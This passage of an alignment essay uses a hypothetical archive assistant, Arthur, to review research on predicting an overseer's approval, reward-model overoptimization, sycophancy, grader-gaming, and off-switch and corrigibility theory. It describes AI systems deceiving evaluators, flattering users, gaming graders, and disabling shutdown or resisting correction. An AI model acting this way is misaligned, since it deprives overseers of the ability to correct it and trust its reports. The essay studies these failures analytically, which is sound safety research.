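Predicting a person's answers from their age, race and politics was hardly better than assuming they would give the most common answer, but using what they had said about themselves helped a lot.

The 2024 results became known for a figure of 85%. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains, this is the simulations' accuracy divided by the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers, not the rate at which the simulations matched people's answers. The same calculation on the newer results gives 72.8/79.5, or about 92%, but giving everyone the most common answer would score 75% on this measure. A more informative result is that the best simulation without special training got about two-thirds of the way from the accuracy of giving the most common answer to the accuracy of people reproducing their own answers.

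The last row of the table also shows a limit on what an overseer-model can achieve. People changed about one answer in five within two weeks, so even a perfect model of Hugh on Monday would often disagree with Hugh two weeks later.

Interviews and surveys also improved predictions of personality, but not of what people did with money. In the economic games, simulations given demographic facts had an average error of 0.27, and those given everything had one of 0.29. People's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21. Perhaps people's accounts of themselves are a better guide to their opinions than to their conduct. If so, Arthur could learn from Hugh's letters what Hugh would say about a plan and still be wrong about what Hugh would do.

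### Digital twins and unfamiliar questions

Researchers call a language model that simulates a particular person a *digital twin*. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave each twin its human counterpart's answers to more than 500 questions. They then invited the same people to 19 new studies and put the same questions to the twins. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job.

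Accuracy here is 1 minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale's range. For example, if Hugh answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and his twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748. Simulations given only 14 demographic facts averaged 0.746, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A model given no information about the person averaged 0.734, and random answers averaged 0.629.

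A twin can score well on this measure without distinguishing one person from another. If Hugh, his sister and his neighbour answer 3, 4 and 5, a model that predicts 4 for all three has an accuracy of 0.89.

Peng and colleagues therefore also measured the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's answers to each question. It averaged 0.20, compared with 0.145 for the demographic simulations and 0.08 for the model given no information about the person. The 500 answers made the simulations slightly better at capturing differences between people, but a correlation of 0.20 still accounts for only about 4% of the variation between them.

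As Peng and colleagues point out, Park's group reported a much higher correlation partly because it calculated the correlation across questions, separately for each person. Nearly everyone agrees more strongly with some statements than with others, so a model can do well on that test by predicting only how people in general respond. Arthur would pass it by predicting that people like keeping family photographs and dislike losing them. To serve Hugh in particular, it would also have to predict where he differs from other people.

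The two studies also asked different kinds of question. Someone's views on religion and politics tend to go together, so an interview gives many clues to their survey answers. It gives fewer clues to how they will react to an unfamiliar article. Park's group also used a newer model in its latest results, which may explain some of the gap. Arthur would ask an overseer-model both kinds of question, but the important ones would often be like those about unfamiliar articles, because they would concern plans that Hugh had never considered.

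Groups seem easier to predict than individuals. The twins' average answer to a question was typically 0.35 standard deviations from the real average, about as accurate as asking ten people. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) predicts how groups of Europeans divide their answers among the available options. On held-out questions from familiar families of surveys, about 4.5% of the predicted answers would have had to move to other options to match the real answers, compared with about 5.6% if the national figures were used for every group. Predictions like these could help an AI whose overseer is a large group, but they don't show which members would object to a plan.

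### Errors that lean one way

The errors in these simulations follow patterns. Peng and colleagues found that the twins resembled one another too closely, relied on stereotypes, represented some groups better than others, had ideological biases and behaved more rationally than people do. If Arthur's errors about Hugh were random, many would cancel out over thousands of small decisions, but errors that follow patterns are less likely to.

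Park and colleagues measured eight such distortions across their whole sample. For example, simulations based on demographics overstated how well people's ideology predicts their other opinions and how much people change their answers in experiments. Adding interviews and surveys roughly halved seven of the eight distortions.

The eighth was excessive rationality. In the economic games, the simulations' choices were too close to those that would earn the most money, and more information about the person didn't reliably correct this. In the *dictator game*, for instance, one player divides some money and the other has no say. A player who cares only about earnings keeps it all, but many people share. A similar error in Arthur's overseer-model could lead Arthur to expect Hugh to accept a profitable plan that Hugh would think unfair.

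A model could also take Hugh for a typical member of some group. If most people with his background throw out near-duplicates, Arthur might treat Hugh's attachment to his as a passing mood. More facts about Hugh should reduce this error, but the twins had hundreds of facts about each person and their predictions still relied on stereotypes.

### Predicting experts' considered judgments

An approval-directed agent needs to predict what its overseer would think after consideration, which is harder than predicting a survey answer. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) come close to testing this in *TASTE*. They asked ten AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by a language model. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

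The test used only judgments in which a researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and scored one proposal at least two points higher than another on a five-point scale, which left 92 pairs of proposals. Researchers from the other discussion pair agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. The other models ranged down to about 41%, and none of them clearly beat chance.

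With 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even Fable 5's result is only narrowly better than chance. The result is also less certain because the pairs reuse the same 50 proposals. The test included leading models from several companies, and only Fable 5 did even that well, so general ability evidently doesn't guarantee the ability to predict these experts.

Some of the errors follow patterns here too. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though they saw the researchers' written instructions not to focus on this. Hiding the question improved their accuracy by 17 points on the pairs where both proposals answered the same question, although there were only 18 such pairs.

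Telling a model in writing to imagine a particular person's judgment may not align it with that person, because the model can judge by something else even when the instruction is clear. Adding examples of the person's past judgments may not solve the problem. Baig and colleagues gave models examples of the researchers' preferences and found that the models often picked up crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. The examples improved results for some models but not others.

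The experts' disagreements are just as relevant to proposals based on considered judgment. Researchers agreed with one another on 53% of pairs of proposals before discussion, and with members of the other discussion pair on 49% afterwards. Agreement rose only among strongly confident judgments, from 59% to 68%. Some disagreements came from misreading a proposal, which discussion can correct. Others came from different expectations about how well a technique would work, or from weighing importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. If Hugh's conclusion about a plan depends on whom he talks to first, "what Hugh would think after consideration" may have more than one answer.

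A reader of *TASTE* objected that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the models reasoned only briefly and couldn't search the web. This is a fair criticism if the test is meant to measure the best the researchers or the models could do. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, so more resources might help other models too.

Related tests had similar results. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), six models wrote research proposals from the literature available in 2025. The paper compares more than 90,000 of these with papers that people published in 2026. The models chose many of the same tasks and methods as the research communities but rarely the same concrete approaches. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,099 machine-learning proposals to compare models' judgments of soundness with those of peer reviewers. According to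 an AI-written summary of the paper, current models are persistently too optimistic. If Arthur's predictions of Hugh had the same fault, Arthur would tend to expect approval for plans that Hugh would reject.

### Reward models as stand-ins for raters

Developers already use predicted approval to train language models. People compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns from their choices to predict which answers raters will prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Like the modelled Hugh, the reward model can score far more answers than a person could, but it usually represents a mixture of raters, and it is a separate program from the language model.

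In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a language model optimises such a score too hard. They used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models to predict its judgments. They then optimised answers for the smaller models' scores and scored the same answers with the large model. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the large model's scores rose and then fell.

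One way to optimise is to generate *n* answers and keep the one with the highest predicted score. For this method, the large model's score approximately followed the curve

*d* × (*α* − *β* × *d*),

where *d* measures how far the selection has moved the answers from the language model's usual behaviour, and *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. For example, if *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.25, the best of 10 answers gets a real score of about 0.83, the best of 150 gets about 1.0, and the best of 22,000 gets only about 0.75. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem.

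This experiment directly shows how optimising an imperfect score can backfire. The large reward model stands in for the real Hugh, and the small one for Arthur's model of him. No human raters judged the final answers, so the experiment can't show how far the large model's judgments differ from people's.

People's own ratings can mislead in the same direction. Lang and Forré describe earlier experiments in which an AI was rewarded for what an evaluator wrongly believed it had done. In one, an agent was supposed to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost, but the simulated overseer couldn't tell which it had reached, and the agent learned to approach the ghost. In another, a language model secretly edited a file so that a simulated evaluator would believe it had completed a checklist. Other studies found that models could mislead people with limited time or expertise into overrating the models' answers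 to questions and programming tasks.

In all these cases, training or selection favours outputs that a judge will approve of, but the trained model need not have a goal about the judge. If raters prefer confident answers, a model can learn to write them without representing the raters at all. In other cases, a model's behaviour does depend on its estimate of who it is talking to.

### Answers that change with the user

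*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with people or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) gave language models questions that began with a short biography of the person asking. For example, the person might describe themselves as a conservative or a liberal and then ask for the model's view on the size of government. The models tended to give the answer such a person would favour, and larger models did so more often.

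Later, in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of an openly available chatbot. The classifiers could predict what the chatbot had inferred about the user's age, gender, education and social class. When the researchers changed the activity to represent a different kind of user, the chatbot's answers changed to suit that user.

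This is stronger evidence than a change in wording, because the researchers changed the representation and the behaviour changed with it. But age and education are much simpler than a person's considered opinion of a plan. And a chatbot that explains a medicine to a child in simpler words isn't necessarily trying to win the child's approval.

Sycophancy has several possible explanations. A model might agree with a conservative user because, in the text it learned from, people often talk to others who share their views. It might have learned to agree because raters rewarded agreement. Or it might choose an answer because it predicts the user will like it. Only the last resembles an approval-directed agent, and even then the model would be aiming for the user's immediate approval instead of the judgment the user would reach after thinking.

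Changing the representation also can't show whether the model uses it as evidence or as the standard. Suppose engineers alter Arthur's overseer-model to predict that Hugh hates the near-duplicates. Arthur will delete them if it wants to do what the real Hugh wants, because its best estimate of his wishes has changed. It will also delete them if its goal is to do whatever the overseer-model approves of. A more informative experiment would leave the altered prediction in place, give Arthur good evidence that the real Hugh doesn't hate the near-duplicates, and see whether Arthur changes its plan.

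### Reasoning about the grader

A model's overseer during training is often an automatic grader or another AI, and recent models sometimes reason about it openly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a category called *verbalized metagaming*, in which a model reasons about how its work will be graded or rewarded. OpenAI looks for this in the *chain of thought*, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering.

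Suppose Arthur is cleaning up a test archive and writes, "The checker only counts files, so I don't need to look at the photographs." This is evidence that Arthur is choosing its actions by predicting the checker's verdict. But thinking about a grader can be innocent. A student might read the marking scheme to find out what a question means, and Arthur might ask what a checker measures to understand what Hugh wants. It matters whether Arthur would still skip the photographs after realising that the checker had missed something Hugh cared about.

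The opposite error is also possible, because a model may have learned what graders reward so thoroughly that it no longer needs to write about them. OpenAI cautions that observing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting, and that readers should consider the results alongside the limits of monitoring and signs that models recognise tests.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks this tendency is visible in ordinary use. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), he writes that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not match what the user intended. He says it can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's reading of users' reports, not a controlled experiment. It also fits two explanations,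 since a model might misunderstand the user's wishes, or understand them and pursue the grader's approval anyway.

### Predicting approval and wanting it

A system can predict very accurately what someone wants without having the goal of providing it. A fraudster, for example, may understand his victim's wishes better than the victim's friends do. Carlsmith accepts this point in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, but notes that language models learn human concepts such as helpfulness and honesty early in training, before developers shape their behaviour. He argues that this makes the concepts more likely to become part of what motivates the models. Natural selection, by contrast, couldn't have aimed early humans at "genetic fitness", because they had no such concept.

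He also thinks people should learn from both the good cases and the bad ones. Simple training methods have produced fairly reliable good behaviour, including in situations somewhat unlike those in training. If every strange incident counts as evidence that alignment is hard, the many ordinary conversations in which nothing goes wrong should count as some evidence to the contrary.

This is a reasonable argument for expecting human concepts to influence a model's goals, but it gives no reason to expect one concept over another. Human writing is full of teachers, examiners and employers, so a language model should understand "what the marker will accept" about as early as "what this person needs". Training on approval could reinforce either. Carlsmith himself thinks it plausible that current systems' motives, to the extent they have any, are quite strange.

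Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, considers some form of reward-seeking the most notable candidate for an unintended motive that would take few resources to satisfy. The organisation's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* distinguishes several versions. An AI might want a grader to give its work a high score. It might want training to reinforce its behaviour, which would actually change a model. Or it might want rewards because they would give it power later. These motives could all produce the same good work while the grader is accurate.

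Redwood Research proposes that developers give an AI of the first kind what it wants by promising it a high score for each task, with a small bonus for good work, as long as they don't catch it undermining their control. The AI would then have less reason to cheat, and any real wish to help might have more influence on what it does.

The proposed safety measure also suggests a test. A guaranteed rating should make Arthur careless if Arthur does careful work only when Hugh's rating depends on it, but it should make little difference if Arthur wants to protect the photographs. The test isn't conclusive, because an AI that expects a hidden check might keep working carefully for its score. Redwood Research notes that an AI may not believe its developers will keep their promise, so the developers would have to keep it during experiments too.

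Asking the AI directly is less reliable. In two informal trials, the essay's author showed Claude Opus 4.6 a draft of the proposal and offered it choices between rewards, including donations to charity. It reluctantly chose a donation in one trial and refused to choose in the other. It generally denied having preferences of its own, and a summary of its reasoning in one trial included "I'm not a reward-seeker that secretly wants a number to go up". The author suspected that the model thought such preferences were unwelcome. If so, its denial may also have been shaped by what it expected its reader to approve of.

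## What happens when the real overseer objects

Developers expect to find many of an AI's mistakes only after building it, and they plan to train those mistakes away. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* argues that this works only if the AI doesn't hide its mistakes or fight the retraining. Suppose Arthur's model of its overseer, Hugh, gives a plan a high rating, but Hugh himself looks at the plan and says "stop". Whether Arthur stops depends on how the objection affects its calculations, and in some designs the objection has no effect on them.

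### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game*, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, describes a very small assistance game (also called *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, or CIRL) in which only Hugh knows the reward function. Arthur moves first and has three options. It can act at once and bypass Hugh, for instance by disabling the switch. It can propose the act and wait for Hugh to either allow it or switch Arthur off. Or it can switch itself off. Any outcome in which Arthur is off is worth 0.

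Say Arthur thinks deleting an album has an 80% chance of being worth +10 to Hugh and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If Hugh always knows which case he is in, he allows the deletion when it is good and blocks it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. If Hugh makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 20 = 6.8.

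| What Arthur believes | Acting at once | Letting Hugh decide |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance the act is good, Hugh never errs | 4 | 8 |
| 80% chance the act is good, Hugh errs 10% of the time | 4 | 6.8 |
| 80% chance the act is good, Hugh decides by tossing a coin | 4 | 2 |
| The act is certainly good, Hugh errs 10% of the time | 10 | 9 |

In the last row, Arthur expects Hugh's only effect to be a 10% chance of blocking a good act, so it bypasses him. If Arthur is wrong and the deletion is worth −20, Hugh loses 20 points, whereas he would have lost 2 on average if Arthur had waited for him.

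Arthur doesn't have to be completely certain for this to happen. If Hugh errs 10% of the time, Arthur stops waiting for him once it is more than about 95% sure that the act is good. If Arthur is 80% sure, it waits only if it thinks Hugh errs less than a third of the time. Arthur can therefore ignore Hugh because it misjudges what he wants or how reliable he is.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for the case where Arthur's belief about the act's value follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The advantage of waiting over Arthur's next best option is

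*σ*² × *s* − |*μ*| × *c*,

where *s* is how sharply Hugh's chance of allowing the act rises with its real value, on average, and *c* is the chance that he overrules Arthur's best guess. The second term is what Arthur would expect to lose if the overruling were random, like a lightning strike. The first is what it gains because Hugh's choice depends on what the act is worth to him. As Arthur becomes certain, *σ*² shrinks to zero and only the loss remains.

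The game also assumes that Hugh knows more about the act than Arthur does. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explicitly assumes that the human knows what the act is worth and the robot doesn't. Hugh probably knows how he feels about an album, but he may not know which of 40,000 near-duplicates he would miss.

An AI is sometimes right to ignore the person at the off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. The calculation is the same as in the last row of the table, and the car is right to ignore the toddler only because its beliefs about the toddler and the journey are accurate. Designers can't avoid this problem by making an AI as uncertain as possible, because an AI that has no idea what people want can't find anything useful to propose.

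### Obeying orders and inferring wishes

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) compare a robot that follows every order with one that uses a person's orders to estimate what the person wants, then does whatever is best by that estimate. They prove that if the inferring robot has a correct model and makes the best use of it, it never does worse on average than the obedient one. It does better if the person isn't perfectly rational, which requires sometimes disobeying. In simulations, an inferring robot obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed an order only when the ordered action was the best one.

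The results change if the model lacks something the person cares about. Suppose Hugh can choose among three clean-ups that free 0, 50 or 100 gigabytes, and Arthur's model of him assumes only that he likes or dislikes free space, with every gigabyte counting the same. Under this model, the best clean-up for Hugh is either the first or the last. Hugh orders the middle one because the files it leaves have captions. No preference that Arthur considers possible would make this the best choice, so Arthur treats the order as a mistake and never follows it.

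In the simulations, robots that were missing features of this kind disobeyed more than they should have, and sometimes did worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots that considered irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than the obedient robot. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving robots models with too many features rather than too few.

They also propose a test for missing features, using a robot that estimates the person's wishes by finding those that would make the orders most probable. This robot follows the first order it receives if any possible wishes would make that order the best one. During a trial period of, say, ten orders, it obeys every order and checks whether it would have followed each one if it had seen no others. If it often wouldn't have, its model is probably missing something, and it keeps obeying. In simulations, this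 robot did better than the ordinary inferring robot when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

The test is useful because it lets Arthur conclude from a surprising order that its model of Hugh is wrong, instead of always concluding that Hugh has made a mistake. Milli and colleagues think robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience until their models are better.

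### Errors the AI doesn't suspect

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when the programmers make a mistake that the AI doesn't know about. In earlier work, the AI had the right formula for the person's reward and was unsure only about a number in it. In Carey's games, the formula has a 10% chance of containing a sign error, and the AI never considers this possibility.

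The unknown number describes what kind of person Hugh is, and the two kinds are equally likely:

| | First kind of Hugh | Second kind of Hugh |
|---|---|---|
| Real value of the risky act | 2 | −50 |
| Value of the risky act by the faulty formula | 2 | 54 |
| Value of the safe act by either formula | 1 | 1 |

Arthur can learn from Hugh's order which kind of Hugh it serves. A working Arthur then chooses correctly, but a faulty one takes the risky act either way, because both 2 and 54 are more than 1. There is a 5% chance that Arthur is faulty and Hugh is of the second kind, which lowers the expected score by 2.5 points. All the other cases together add at most 1.45 points, so Hugh would do better not to use Arthur.

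Carey then adds a shutdown command, worth 0, that Hugh can give after Arthur has started the risky act. The faulty Arthur ignores it for the same reason. Arthur is uncertain in this game, but about the wrong thing, so the off-switch theorem doesn't apply. The theorem assumes that the AI's beliefs about the reward are correct given the evidence.

If programmers hard-code Arthur to obey the shutdown command, Hugh can use Arthur safely. He orders the safe act, which a working Arthur performs for 1 point, and shuts Arthur down if it starts the risky act instead. This earns Hugh 0.9 points on average. But if Arthur can reach the same result in a way that leaves Hugh unable to give the command, the faulty Arthur does so.

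Carey considers two fixes. One is to reward Arthur generously for shutting down, but then a working Arthur shuts down too and Hugh gets nothing. The other is *utility indifference*, which in its simple form gives Arthur as much reward for shutting down as it expects to get by continuing. This works if avoiding the button has a small downside for Arthur, but fails if avoiding it brings even a slight benefit, such as letting Arthur use the button's hardware for something else.

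Carey also describes an error that the test for missing features wouldn't detect. In an archive version of the example, Arthur's software treats "move to the backup disk" and "delete" as one action, "remove". Hugh gives ten orders to move files to the backup disk. Arthur sees ten orders to remove files, finds that its model explains them perfectly, and passes the test. When Arthur starts acting on its own estimate, it deletes the files.

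Carey chose the numbers to make the fault disastrous, so these games show that deference can fail, though not how often it would. But sign errors can happen without careless typing, as in the earlier photo format example, where Arthur got the sign of Hugh's preference wrong by overlooking a pre-ticked box. People need an off switch most when something else has already gone wrong, so the switch shouldn't depend on the rest of the system being right.

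Carey recommends a small, simple module that monitors for shutdown commands and can override everything else. Programmers could rigorously verify its code. The rest of the AI must have no incentive to remove or avoid the module, and some small incentive to keep it, even when its other beliefs are badly wrong. Carey thinks it is quite feasible to describe such a system as an assistance game. The module needs no model of Hugh, but the design still depends on the AI's incentives, which failed in the patched games.

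### The problem of fully updated deference

Another objection applies even to an AI that starts out very unsure of what people want. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out the argument, which comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky. With Arthur as the AI, it goes roughly like this:

1. Arthur's designers give it a rule for working out its goal from evidence about Hugh. Arthur doesn't yet know what goal the rule will lead to.
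2. Arthur lets Hugh stop it because Hugh's choices currently serve that goal better than Arthur's best guess does.
3. If Hugh's choices serve the goal, they are evidence about it, so Arthur can learn the goal by studying him.
4. Once Arthur has learned everything it can, Hugh's objections tell it nothing new, and it has no further reason to defer.
5. Arthur can foresee this, so it may prefer to avoid being shut down now, finish learning, and then act.
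6. The designers' rule is probably wrong somewhere, so the goal Arthur ends up with differs from what Hugh wants. Arthur then has a reason to resist correction, including any attempt to correct the rule.

Arbital illustrates the fifth step with an AI that considers three possible goals. It starts to pursue the first, sees its programmers approaching the off switch, and concludes that the right goal must be one of the other two. If a compromise between those two would score 40 whichever is right, and the programmers would score 60 on the right one by shutting the AI down and carrying on alone, then shutting down is better than compromising. But the AI could score 100 by avoiding shutdown, finding out which goal is right, and pursuing it.

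Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised this limitation of their game, in which the robot can learn what Hugh wants only from his decision at the switch. They note that a robot with other sources of information may have an incentive to disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide.

If designers try to block the third step by making Arthur believe it can't learn the goal from Hugh's behaviour, the second step fails too, because Arthur then has no reason to think that Hugh's choices serve the goal. Uncertainty that Arthur can never resolve doesn't help either, because Arthur would maximise the expected score over the remaining possibilities, just like an agent with a fixed goal.

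A defender of assistance games can challenge the sixth step. If the designers' rule is right, a fully informed Arthur wants what Hugh wants, and Hugh is mistaken when Arthur overrules him. Arbital accepts this, but replies that anyone who could write such a rule would already have solved the problem of aligning a superintelligence. The disagreement is therefore mostly about misspecification. The argument shows that designers who make an AI uncertain still have to find a rule that leads it to the right goal in the end.

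Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives a comic example of a wrong rule. An AI announces that it will fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour, though it isn't quite sure which colour that is. Such an AI might carefully ask people about colours, but no answer could teach it that they don't want paperclips.

Another reply is that an AI may take a long time to learn everything it can, and its uncertainty makes it more cautious until then. People could use that time to improve the rule. The fifth step is meant to answer this, but its strength depends on what Arthur expects to happen after it stops. In the example with three goals, shutdown is permanent. If Arthur expects Hugh to switch it on again after a conversation, it loses very little by pausing, and it can learn from what he tells it. The argument is much stronger when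 Hugh intends to change Arthur's rule, because an Arthur with the new rule would do things that are wrong by its present rule.

Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes what designers would want instead. The AI should accept that its formula for learning from people may be wrong in a way that isn't just one more uncertainty to include in the calculation. Nobody knows how to write this down. Arbital's discussion of fully updated deference compares it to a puzzle called *Death in Damascus*, in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells a man he will die in whichever city he chooses, Damascus or Aleppo. The AI would similarly have to believe that whatever it concludes about its goal will be wrong, even after it allows for that error, and that shutting down is the only good choice.

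### Objections when the model is the standard

In all these games, Hugh's objection is at least supposed to be evidence about the goal. If Arthur uses its model of Hugh as the standard, the objection no longer serves as evidence, because only the modelled Hugh's view of it counts.

Suppose Arthur is about to delete the near-duplicates to make room for tonight's backup, which will otherwise fail. Hugh tells it to stop. The modelled Hugh, who knows about the backup, rates carrying on at 8 and stopping at 3, so Arthur carries on. By its own standard, Arthur is doing what it should, since this is what Hugh would want if he knew what Arthur knows.

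Arthur could use this reasoning to dismiss almost any objection. The modelled Hugh can take into account everything Arthur knows, and the real Hugh can't, so Arthur can always attribute a disagreement to the real Hugh's ignorance. An accurate model would usually prevent this, because most people want software to stop when they tell it to, even if it has a good reason to continue. They know that its reason might be bad. But an objection to a plan that the model rated highly is a sign that the model may be inaccurate. A value learner can respond by trusting its model less, whereas an agent that uses the model as the standard consults the same model about what to do with the objection.

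### Consulting Hugh even when Arthur is sure

As one remedy, Christiano suggests in the Arbital essay on approval-directed agents that Arthur should sometimes consult the real Hugh even when it already knows what he wants. In the last row of the off-switch table, Arthur was certain that deletion was good, and acting scored 10 while waiting scored 9. If Arthur predicts that Hugh would take off 5 points for any permanent deletion he hadn't agreed to, acting scores only 5, so Arthur asks him first.

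Arthur doesn't have to be right about the photographs, as long as it is right that Hugh wants a say in permanent deletions. This is an improvement because Arthur has far more evidence about whether Hugh wants to be asked. Hugh can react every week to being asked or not asked, but he may never have mentioned a particular album.

The remedy still depends on the overseer-model in two ways. First, Arthur has to recognise which decisions are important, and the error that makes it delete the album can also make the album seem unimportant. If Arthur thinks the photographs are worthless copies, it may see no reason to ask about them. Second, Arthur has to give Hugh's answer the right weight. If the model predicts that Hugh would want Arthur to discount a hasty "no", Arthur can ask him, be told "no", and delete the album anyway.

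### Making correctability the only goal

Harms (2024), in *0. CAST* (short for "corrigibility as singular target"), proposes building AIs whose only goal is to be corrigible. An AI that also has the goal of curing cancer has a reason to resist being shut down, because it can't cure cancer while it is off. Making corrigibility the only goal removes this conflict. The AI would still cure cancer if the person in charge asked it to, because obeying is part of leaving that person in control.

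Suppose Arthur has spare computing time and is almost certain that Hugh would love to have his albums in date order. A value learner that confident might sort them as a surprise. Under Harms's proposal, Arthur leaves them alone, or perhaps tells Hugh that it could sort them. Its opinion of what Hugh would like no longer determines its goal, so an error in that opinion does much less harm. This also answers part of the argument about fully updated deference. Arthur isn't deferring to learn what Hugh wants, so it doesn't stop deferring once it knows.

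*0. CAST* argues that corrigibility is a fairly simple concept, and that an AI that is almost corrigible may help its developers make it more so. Harms is unsure about the second claim, because there are also reasons to expect such an AI to become less corrigible over time. He has since identified flaws in that claim. He also offered a mathematical measure of corrigibility, but later added a note that it had "failed catastrophically". The measure subtracted a term meant to define powerlessness, and an agent could raise its score by making the world terrible by the standards of most possible values.

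There is very little experimental evidence. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, Harms described a design with no moral values of its own and no preference about being shut down. The notes to the interview report essentially no benchmarks or training runs that test the idea.

The goal still refers to a person. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, want an AI to aim above all to empower "designated human principals" to guide, correct and control it. A principal is the person an agent works for, so Arthur's principal is Hugh. Harms (2024), in *2. Corrigibility Intuition*, describes a corrigible agent as one that sees itself as a flawed tool and focuses on helping its principal fix those flaws. Harms admits that "flaws", "principal" and "agent" are vague.

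Arthur therefore needs to know whether the person typing is Hugh, and whether "leave it for now" is a correction or a remark about something else. It also needs some idea of what it means for Hugh to be in control, since he isn't if Arthur has talked him into every decision. Arthur needs to know much less about Hugh's tastes than a value learner does, but it still needs a model of him. If a thief becomes the principal, Arthur will be just as corrigible to the thief.

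### Ranking deference above the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026) ranks the ordinary task below four other goals. From highest to lowest, these are to wait for the human's decision, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, and avoid closing off future options. The goals' weights are far enough apart that doing the task well can never make up for failing to wait.

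As a simplified example, suppose Arthur scores +100 for waiting and −100 for acting alone, and every task is worth between −20 and +20 points. The Arthur that was certain about the deletion now gets 10 − 100 = −90 for acting and 9 + 100 = 109 for waiting, so it waits. Arthur now waits however certain it is, whereas in the original game it waited because it was uncertain.

This also avoids an odd result that Nayebi reports from earlier work on the off-switch game. When the human and the robot each see only part of the situation, giving the human more information can make an ordinary robot less willing to wait. With Nayebi's weights, the robot waits regardless of what either of them knows.

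Nayebi proves that an agent with these goals always waits in the one-round game, and extends the guarantee to longer games in which the agent can create other agents. If the agent has learned its goals imperfectly, the chance of a failure is at most a constant times the size of the errors. The one-round version of this result assumes that the learned score is off by at most a fixed amount in every situation. Rare, huge errors, which did the damage when Arthur searched through many plans, would violate that assumption.

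Waiting for Hugh doesn't guarantee good results. Nayebi shows that a corrigible agent can still do harm on average. Hugh is guaranteed to benefit only if shutting down is harmless on average and he is *vigilant*, meaning that he switches Arthur off whenever his information implies that stopping would be better. Hugh might manage this for one album, but if Arthur asks him about 500 deletions a day, Hugh will probably start clicking "yes" without looking.

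In the game, "wait for the human" is one of three moves, and the human can only reply ON or OFF. Outside the game, Arthur has to work out which of its actions count as waiting for Hugh. If it has learned that waiting means pausing until someone clicks "OK", it might accept a click from a script Hugh wrote years ago to dismiss pop-up windows. It also has to interpret replies other than ON or OFF, such as "not the ones from the wedding".

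Arthur needs to know much less about Hugh to recognise him and understand "stop" than to predict what he would conclude about 40,000 photographs, so errors in recognising Hugh or understanding "stop" should be rarer. But they are harder for Hugh to repair, because Arthur wouldn't recognise his correction as a correction.

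## Whether to keep updating the model or freeze it

A correction from Hugh has a lasting effect only if Arthur's overseer-model keeps learning from him, which seems a good reason never to freeze it. But a model that keeps learning can learn the wrong things, and Arthur can influence what it learns, so designers also have reasons to freeze it at some point.

### Two dilemmas about learning values

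In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes calls this choice the *visceral reaction updating dilemma*. He imagines a system that gives an AI labels for what is good or bad, or honest or dishonest. The labels train the AI's immediate positive and negative reactions to things, and those reactions influence what it wants. Engineers can let the system keep supplying labels or stop it.

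If training on new labels continues, new technology or some other change eventually creates situations where the labels no longer match what the designers intended. Suppose Hugh labels Arthur's clean-ups by looking through the archive, and this works for years. Then Arthur gets an image generator that can redraw a lost photograph from its caption well enough to fool Hugh. Hugh now gives good labels to clean-ups that replace real photographs with generated ones, and each of these labels teaches Arthur to care less about the real ones.

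If the labels stop, Arthur keeps learning about the world, and what it learned from the old labels no longer means what it did. For example, Hugh's labels might have taught Arthur to protect "originals", which then meant files straight from the camera. Later, Arthur's storage system keeps one master picture of each scene and records every other shot as a list of differences from it. No file is now an original in the old sense. Arthur could protect the masters, the lists or neither, and it will get no new labels to help it choose.

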